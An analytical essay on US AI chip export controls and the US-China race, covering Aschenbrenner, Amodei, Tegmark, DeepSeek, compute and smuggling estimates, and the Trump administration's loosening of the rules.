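Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful" because a government that fears superintelligence will also see that it might never recover from falling a few months behind, so it will be tempted to cheat and will expect others to. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more, whereas a secret AI programme might give one side a decisive advantage. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United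 States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

Situational Awareness praises the chip controls as "incredibly prescient", but Aschenbrenner did not expect them to secure the lead. China could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process used for the A100, and he estimated that Chinese chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. The overall handicap was smaller, because AI chips account for only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. China could also build power stations faster. He worried most about theft of the algorithms or of a finished model, so his first priority was tighter security at the laboratories.

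### Would the leader slow down?

The plan to lead assumes that very powerful AI is coming soon, that its abilities will then increase rapidly, and that whoever builds it first will have a lasting advantage. Amodei is more tentative than Aschenbrenner about the lasting advantage. The safety argument also assumes that the leader will use some of its lead to be careful.

Critics first attacked the forecast of AGI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare that August, thought it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI takes longer, there is no need for a desperate race. Rapid progress since then has weakened this objection. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 retrospective, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

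The assumption that the leader will slow down is weaker, and the safety argument depends on it. If the leader never slows down, a two-year lead provides no more safety than a two-month one.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to make the decision. According to *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his proposal, the laboratories would "voluntarily" join a national effort, in a relationship like the one Boeing and Lockheed have with the Pentagon, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A single authority could then order a pause. But the officials in charge would have spent years telling Congress that the nation's survival depended on winning. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because frightened governments will race, but he does not explain why the same fear would allow one of them to stop. The lead is also a military advantage, which every month spent on safety would reduce and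 which hawks in the same government would want to keep.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan Amodei has since proposed, in June 2026, to give governments the legal power to block or withdraw a powerful model if independent testers find an unacceptable risk, including a risk of losing control. This would at least take the decision away from the company. But a power over deployment might not cover a model that a company uses only in its own research, where Aschenbrenner expects the sudden jump. The idea also had little political support when the two essays were new. Axios (2025) reported that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

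A leader would also need to know that its lead was real. It can test its own models but has to guess what a rival is doing in secret. Aschenbrenner thought that China could infiltrate American laboratories almost trivially, so a Chinese project two years behind might catch up overnight by stealing a model. Unless the Americans could rule that out, they would have to act as though their lead were very short. Better security would help, and inspections in China would help more, but inspections would require a kind of agreement that Aschenbrenner thought impossible until the race was over.

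Rival American companies are a further difficulty. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety level is at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With several rivals, the smallest of these ratios sets the limit. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.4, with complete enmity (*e* = 1), and leads another American company by 0.05, with an enmity of 0.5. The ratio is 0.4 for the Chinese rival and 0.1 for the American one, so the leader's safety level can be at most 0.1, and doubling its lead over the Chinese company would not raise this limit.

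So a national lead provides extra time only if the American companies stop together. Aschenbrenner's merger would make them one team. Without a merger, they would need an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them even from joint safety testing. An agreement to delay their products would presumably carry more legal risk. Felstead proposes adapting antitrust policy to allow cooperation on safety.

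Despite these problems, a weaker version of Aschenbrenner's claim holds. A developer that wants to slow down can do so more easily if it has a lead. But someone still has to persuade or force the developer to slow down, because chip controls don't do either.

### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He agreed that AGI might come soon, but thought it would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He called the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. A two-year lead is little use if the control problem takes decades to solve.

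Tegmark mainly objected to Amodei's call for "scaling quickly", which he expected to make China race too and lead both sides to cut corners. He did not argue separately against withholding chips.

Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", which he defined as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft. A company would have to show, with numbers, that an AGI system was safe before releasing it, and the standards would also cover the development of systems that might prove uncontrollable. He thought countries could begin without a treaty, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the American government wants a company to build something that would overthrow it. Once both countries had restricted AGI at home, they would have a reason to press others to do the same.

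Readers on LessWrong raised several objections. One suspected that Amodei thought permanent dictatorship much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Another pointed out that the two probabilities are connected, because human dictators can rule forever only if humans stay in control of AI. Suppose two people both put the chance of permanent dictatorship at 70% if humans keep control. If one gives humans a 90% chance of keeping control and the other gives them 20%, their estimates of the overall risk of dictatorship are 63% and 14%. They could therefore disagree about whether to race even if they had the same opinion of the Chinese government.

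Other readers thought tool AI would not solve the problem. One wrote that because Tegmark defined it as controllable, his proposal came close to saying "build AI safely". Another expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to put dangerous AI within reach of home computers in about ten years, so governments would have to police private machines as well as data centres. A third asked what Tegmark would do if China clearly refused to hold back. He answered that both countries would restrain themselves out of self-interest, but admitted that their leaders did not yet understand the danger, which leaves open what to do if they never understand it.

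Some defenders of racing also reject the suicide analogy. They think the first developer could test a powerful system in isolation before releasing it, and that if the tests showed danger, a treaty would be easier to negotiate. This argument depends on the isolation working and on the developer stopping if the results are bad.

### The critique of "AGI realism"

Aschenbrenner called his outlook "AGI realism". In early 2025 a student of international relations criticized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly disputing the idea that a technological lead becomes lasting power. The United States spent $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan and still withdrew, because countries rarely commit everything they have to a war. American dominance after 1991 also did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, which counts against hopes of making such dominance permanent. If other countries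 would not follow an AI-armed United States willingly, it might have to threaten them. The student feared decades of close calls like those of the Cold War, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century.

The obvious answer is that superintelligence would be a much greater advantage than any in these examples. The critic partly conceded this, agreeing that if there is a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence, it would clearly be better for the United States to reach the latter before China. But the critic doubted that such a break exists and thought that, if it did, the United States would have too little time to use its position well.

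*Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that describing AI as a matter of national survival encourages governments to create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner expected China to notice the stakes anyway, as AI companies grew and their systems began to do the work of software engineers. If he was right, his essay could have made a race start sooner but did not create the reasons for one.

Other critics doubted that the United States, the likely leader, deserved so much trust. One of Tegmark's readers, who lived in neither the United States nor China, saw the United States as more violent and reckless and asked for a serious argument that it should win. Current Affairs later accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. In a 2026 essay, Amodei did address the danger that democracies could misuse AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect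 themselves from their own AI* reports that he wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

A much cruder version of the idea of winning reached Congress in November 2024, in the *2024 Annual Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating, which moves their orders ahead of others. The Reuters story that Larks posted on the forum noted that the commission gave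 no specific investment strategy.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, looked for the evidence behind the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found nothing in the report's 793 pages to support this, and the few mentions of AGI were all in the passages recommending an American programme. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI did not look to him like a plan for superintelligence either. Its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, close to what market analysts were forecasting for China anyway.

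Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds. Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four and the United States had dozens.

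One forum reader replied that a plan from 2017 says little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that careless drafting does not make AGI less important. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was itself evidence against one. That would be more persuasive if the commission had clearly looked hard, but the few pages it gave to AGI suggest that it had not. Lovely showed that the commission had not made its case, but he did not show that China was not racing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), by the commission's researchers, later gave some support to his view of Chinese priorities. It emphasises China's use of cheap, open models in factories, logistics and robotics, though it still describes the two countries as locked in a contest over AI.

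Lovely also complained that the commission had no plan for controlling what it wanted to build. The commission adopted the goal of winning, but not Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would give the United States room to pause or Amodei's plan to share the benefits afterwards.

### Denying chips without joining a race

Safety advocates could oppose the commission and still support chip controls. The student who attacked AGI realism did both, recommending strong export controls alongside international cooperation. The student objected to developing superintelligence as fast as possible, but did not ask the United States to give it up and wanted liberal democracies to have the most influence over AI.

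An example shows why this position is consistent. Suppose American developers are six years from dangerous AI and Chinese developers are seven. Controls that delay China by a year create a two-year lead and leave everyone six years to prepare. A crash programme that saves the Americans a year also creates a two-year lead, but leaves only five years. A hawk who cares mainly about the size of the lead has reason to want both policies. For someone who fears any developer losing control, the crash programme has the drawback of leaving a year less to prepare than the controls do.

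Aschenbrenner could reply that a year of safety work is worth more at the end, when researchers have the dangerous systems to study. Losing the year would then be acceptable, provided the leader did pause. People who doubted that it would pause did not have this reason to accept the commission's plan.

Safety advocates also disagreed with one another about racing. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark later described a camp that wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considered superintelligence inevitable. A user who reposted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded, with dismay, that most of the money and influence in effective altruism was in that camp. This was one person's impression, but Amodei led one of the largest AI companies, and in 2024 he was asking for both chip controls and faster American development.

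## January 2025: DeepSeek and the evidence on what the controls achieve

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well as o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, the model it built R1 from. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. If a Chinese company could get this close to the American frontier for so little money, the controls seemed to have failed.

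Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be helping China, because Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that the United States needed smarter controls. R1 could support either conclusion because nobody outside DeepSeek knew exactly which chips the company had or what it would have built with more of them.

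The $5.6 million figure was less remarkable than it looked. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told the House science committee that it left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. V3 was therefore good evidence of what a talented team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but not of how well the stricter rule that followed would work.

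The idea that scarcity breeds efficiency has some support. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told the House committee on China that efficiency is much more central to the work of Chinese laboratories than to that of American ones, largely out of necessity. But American companies can adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes and use it on more chips. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander finds Chinese models no more efficient than American ones, and asks why people who think scarcity is good for engineers never propose limiting American laboratories' access to chips.

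### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called V3 impressive engineering but roughly what people following the field should have expected. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. V3 came most of a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he judged it weaker by enough to account for another twofold difference in cost. Together, these would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3 was between five and six times cheaper, a smaller saving than expected.

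R1 interested Amodei less. Companies had only just begun to teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains then, so several companies could afford to compete. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many chips too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and they might use them to build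 better ones and keep their lead. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size.

A China hawk could have made all of these arguments. Amodei gave the safety argument about a week later, when ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about races came to support the controls. He answered that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down, but that with a two-year lead the United States might use six months to make its own systems safe. He added that holding back a rival leaves more time for this work than accelerating does. He admitted that the plan "may be futile". Amodei held both groups' reasons and explained how they fit together, which is closer to frame bridging than anything in the White House's 2022 decisions.

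Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and some of the replies to Amodei's essay were scathing. In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, Wolf, who co-founded the main platform for sharing open models, complained that Amodei relied on unpublished tests and vague costs. He also thought it artificial to describe an arms race when anyone could download one side's model. That is a fair point about R1, but DeepSeek could stop publishing its models at any time, and a company that downloads one still needs chips to run it for millions of users.

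One LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China would be able to steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, so the United States would not have them to itself. Another replied that even then China probably would not have enough computing power to use them competitively. If the reply is right, the controls offer some protection even if the laboratories fail to keep their models secure.

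Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from chat groups of Chinese engineers and investors. One participant told Amodei that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter". An engineer's longer rebuttal agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek had followed the existing trend, but concluded that export controls could change the pace of AI progress but not its direction. That conclusion would disappoint a hawk who wants to shut China out, but a change of pace matters to a safety advocate who wants more time.

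### How much computing power each country has

By late 2026 there was much better evidence than the cost of training one model. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese share may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with a different set of Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

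The gap between the countries' chip designers is wider. Epoch AI compares their output in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Memory limits Huawei's production, so Epoch estimated its output by adding up the high-bandwidth memory and substitutes available to it from each source. The estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate.

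Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high Huawei production, 2 million chips in 2026, and still arrived at 4%. The Institute for Progress, comparing Huawei with all American production, estimated 1 to 2%.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's lag is better evidence that the controls work than anything about DeepSeek, because Huawei is short of the things the controls restrict. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the lithography machines needed to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 relied on stockpiles of TSMC processors and South Korean memory, which Epoch assumes will run out in 2026. If Huawei can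 use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Some of the difference in total compute has nothing to do with the controls. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the best chips, but it is hard to believe they would spend twelve times as much.

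Chinese companies say they are short of chips. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress, and American companies cannot get all the chips they want either. But there is other evidence that Chinese chips are a poor substitute. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and the company still answered most of its users' requests on Western hardware. Other developers have managed better. Zhipu, for example, built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

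### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes China's total harder to estimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covered 2024 and 2025 together. It started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that figure up by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public. As a check, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle.

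Epoch's combined median estimate of smuggled compute was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI compute, which would total about 2 million H100-equivalents. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled. The two calculations are not fully independent, because they use some of the same press reports and the grey-market estimate relies heavily on the CNAS model.

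These figures cast doubt on Amodei's claim that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch values the two largest alleged schemes at $4.2 billion for about 250,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, its median estimate for smuggled chips comes to about $11 billion. "Millions of chips" has also become a poor threshold, since China as a whole already had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch's median is a large addition to China's compute, but it is only about 3% of the world's AI compute and is small relative to the American total.

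Rented chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, not who uses them, and the smuggling estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to set an upper limit. It estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent. That is more than four times what China has at home, and Chinese companies do not rent all of it, so the limit rules out very little. The Institute for Progress's forecast that rented compute will make up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2027 is more useful, but it predates the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

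Feith shares the hawks' usual objection to renting chips, that China gets most of the strategic benefit. Amodei was less worried in early 2025 because the owner can cut off a customer, but he still wanted large-scale renting stopped before AI became very powerful.

### From a ratio to a lead in years

A ratio of computing power means little until it is turned into time. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and both countries' compute grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years China's compute will have grown by a factor of *g*ᵗ, so it will match today's American level when *g*ᵗ = *R*. The lead in years is therefore

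*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If *g* is 4, a 30-fold advantage is worth 3.40 / 1.39, or about 2.5 years. A 1.7-fold advantage is worth about 5 months.

Alexander's essay compares the compute that the United States and China would each add in 2026, using projections by the Institute for Progress. Without smuggling or new exports, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If Washington also allowed sales of an advanced Nvidia chip then under discussion, the ratio would fall to 1.7, which Alexander sometimes rounds to 2. He contrasts 30 with 1.7, but this overstates the effect of the sales, because smuggling alone would already have lowered the ratio to 10. The figure of 30 is also uncertain, since a later Institute for Progress analysis put the ratio without exports or smuggling between 21 and 49, depending on the numerical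 precision assumed for the chips' calculations.

These ratios describe one year's new chips. For all chips added since 2022, Epoch's shares give a ratio of about 7. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though the compute used for the largest training runs may grow at a different rate. The same ratio is a longer lead when growth is slower. At 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold advantage is a lead of about two years.

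But the best Chinese models are less than two years behind. In mid-2024 Sihao Huang of RAND put the gap at a year and a half to two years. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind American models, and in April 2026 Chan described the gap as "several months or more" on a wide range of benchmarks. These are different people's judgments, made in different ways, but they don't suggest that the gap in models has widened along with the gap in chips.

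Better algorithms probably explain much of the discrepancy. Amodei guessed that they make each chip four times as useful every year. If he is right and both countries get them at about the same time, China's effective compute grows tenfold a year (2.5 × 4) and reaches today's American level in about 10 months (ln 7 / ln 10 years). That is close to the measured gap, though the match may be partly luck because the fourfold figure is a guess.

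| American advantage in compute | What it describes | Lead if *g* = 4 | Lead if *g* = 2.5 | Lead if *g* = 2.5 and both sides share fourfold better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | Chips added in 2026, without smuggling or new exports | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 18 months |
| **10** | The same, with smuggling | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 12 months |
| **7** | All chips added since 2022 | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 10 months |
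| **1.7** | Chips added in 2026, with large American sales | 5 months | 7 months | 3 months |

Distillation also shortens the lead. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them, which costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. It also helps a follower more than a leader, because somebody must build the stronger model first.

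The formula also assumes that each country puts the same share of its chips into its leading project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure, since China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the Americans. If China gave its leading project three times the share that the United States gives its own, a sevenfold American advantage would shrink to 2.3 times, and the lead in the table's last column would fall from ten months to between four and five.

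CSIS thought China could already match the largest American clusters, then about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. Judging by one large site, keeping up has probably been difficult. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China may have bigger sites that outsiders don't know about, and CSIS expected it to hide them. But CSIS expected improvised collections of chips to become inadequate once a single model needs millions of chips, so the controls may matter more later than they did for R1.

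### Alexander's comparison with safety laws

Alexander used these ratios to answer people who say that AI safety laws would make the United States lose to China. He estimated that the laws under discussion, which mostly require companies to test their models and publish safety policies, would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training. At 2%, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times larger than China's best could still train one 9.8 times larger. By the formula, with *g* at 4, losing 2% of compute shortens the American lead by about five days, while letting the ratio fall from 10 to 2 shortens it by about fourteen months. Alexander accused some opponents of safety laws, including the White House adviser David Sacks, of worrying about the smaller loss while supporting the chip sales.

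Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes the 1 or 2% figure. It argues that Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 people or 2.5% of staff, slows the company down by much more than 2.5%. The objection matters because a company that must by law wait three months for approval loses those months however many chips it owns. The essay also argues that the answer depends on how fast AI begins to improve itself and how soon China could catch up. The two essays mostly agree on chips, since Strange Loop Canon thinks embargoes are probably good even though they help Huawei.

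Alexander's essay is also evidence on whether safety advocates adopted the hawks' reasons. He accepted the idea of a race for the sake of argument, but then wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because people who take superintelligence seriously do not want dictators to have it. Few of the forum users who debated the controls in 2022 made that argument.

### What counts as success

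For someone who wants a safety margin, a ten-month lead may be enough to justify the policy. Amodei's six-month pause would fit within that lead, but not within the three-month lead that the table gives for a ratio of 1.7. This is why a safety advocate might care a great deal about chip sales that shorten the lead only by months. But the margin is useful only if the leader pauses, and the chip data don't show that it would.

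Feith judges the controls by whether they give the United States a durable advantage in compute, and by that measure they are working well because Huawei is falling further behind. They look less successful to a hawk who compares the two countries' models. Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and after four years of controls the American lead is several months or a little more. The lead might have been even smaller without them, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with free access to Nvidia's chips.

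A lead in models may also not give hawks the superiority they want. Chan and Alexander both think that China is concentrating on putting AI to use in factories, robots and weapons. An army with a slightly older model in thousands of drones could be more dangerous than one with a better model in a data centre. Chan adds that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up China's chip industry in the long term. Feith replies that China would pursue its own chips anyway, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to end by 2030.

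Export promoters measure success by sales, and by that measure the same years look like a defeat. Nvidia once had nearly the whole Chinese market for AI chips, but Chinese companies had 41% of it by 2025, according to figures Chan cites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused.

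How much this loss matters depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026) took up a point that Sullivan had made with a co-author in Foreign Affairs. If superintelligence is close, a delay of a few years could decide who gets it first, and strict controls make sense. If progress levels off, the delay gains little, while American companies lose the high end of the world's largest chip market and Chinese companies fill the gap. The paper argued that gains from scaling had stalled and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable, so it favoured looser controls.

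AI has advanced too quickly since then for that premise to hold. By June, Feith was citing Anthropic's Mythos model to senators as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks. But the conditional part of the Brookings argument is sound, and it matters more for some supporters of the controls than for others. Feith's testimony focused on precision warfare and state surveillance, which today's AI already makes easier, so most of his case would still hold during a long plateau. A safety advocate who supports the controls to gain a few months before superintelligence would have much less reason to defend them if superintelligence were decades away.

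## 2025: the Trump administration loosens the controls

In January 2025, with a week left in office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. By December Donald Trump had dropped that extension and agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that scores more than three times the Bureau of Industry and Security's licence threshold. The former officials who had designed the controls now had to defend them from outside the government.

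### The Diffusion Framework

Biden's last chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China and other adversaries could buy practically none, as before. All other countries, including India and nearly two dozen NATO members, fell in between.

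Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives each middle-tier country's cap for 2025 to 2027 as 790 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 points each. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

Companies could also get their own allowances by meeting security standards. A large American cloud company could build in most countries if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could put at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

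The rule also controlled the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. No existing model had reached that level. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise as they improved.

Safety advocates would have recognised more of their concerns in the official reasons for the controls than in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could assist armies, hackers and mass surveillance. The assessment's list covers misuse but not AI escaping human control.

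Hawks and safety advocates backed the rule together. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, jointly praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal, and the House committee on China urged the administration to go ahead. Oracle, which rents out computing power, called the rule "history's worst government technology idea". Oracle and Nvidia expected it to push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that China had few chips to spare, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips.

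Some safety groups hoped the new administration would keep the policy. Axios (2025) reported that in February several of them urged the Senate to confirm Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary, partly because he supported export controls. One was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. In April Anthropic asked the government to keep the Framework and lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could get without a licence. Nvidia mocked Anthropic's claim that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters.

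On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. In December The Jerusalem Post still described the rule as one that Trump had vowed to abolish.

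### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision ended sales of the A800 and H800. It does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which keeps it under the threshold, but it reads its memory faster. A chip has to read through the model's parameters to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model. The Bureau's formula did not measure memory, and reasoning models such as R1 made this omission more important because they generate so much text.

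NVIDIA (2025) told investors that on 9 April the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and on any chip with equal memory or interconnect bandwidth. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It said it was worried that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. NVIDIA expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

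Three months later the administration reversed itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July, and Nvidia then announced that the government had assured it of licences. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Lutnick described the sales as part of negotiations over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and that come mainly from China.

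In August Trump offered to allow H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia warned investors of possible lawsuits. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s that year, so the government's share could have been $2.4 billion. The fee did not reduce the danger that the April restriction was meant to address, and it gave the government a financial interest in approving sales.

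Hardly any chips were shipped to China at first. Lutnick told CNBC the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they steered developers away from the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, the company said that some Chinese customers had licences but that it had shipped no H20s under them.

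### The case for selling

David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, and Huang were the leading export promoters. Developers write their programs for a particular family of chips and software, and find it hard to switch to another. Sacks and Huang therefore argued that if most of the world builds on American products, American companies will set the standards. ABS News Service's *Nvidia Says U.S. Has Lifted Restrictions on A.I. Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports that Huang likened this to the dominance of the dollar. The White House's *AI Action Plan* also predicts that whichever country has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the standards. Sacks and Huang repeated the older argument that controls send customers, and so money for research, to Huawei instead of Nvidia.

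This plan works only if China agrees to depend on American chips. The H20 episode showed that Beijing did not want to once Lutnick had explained the purpose of that dependence.

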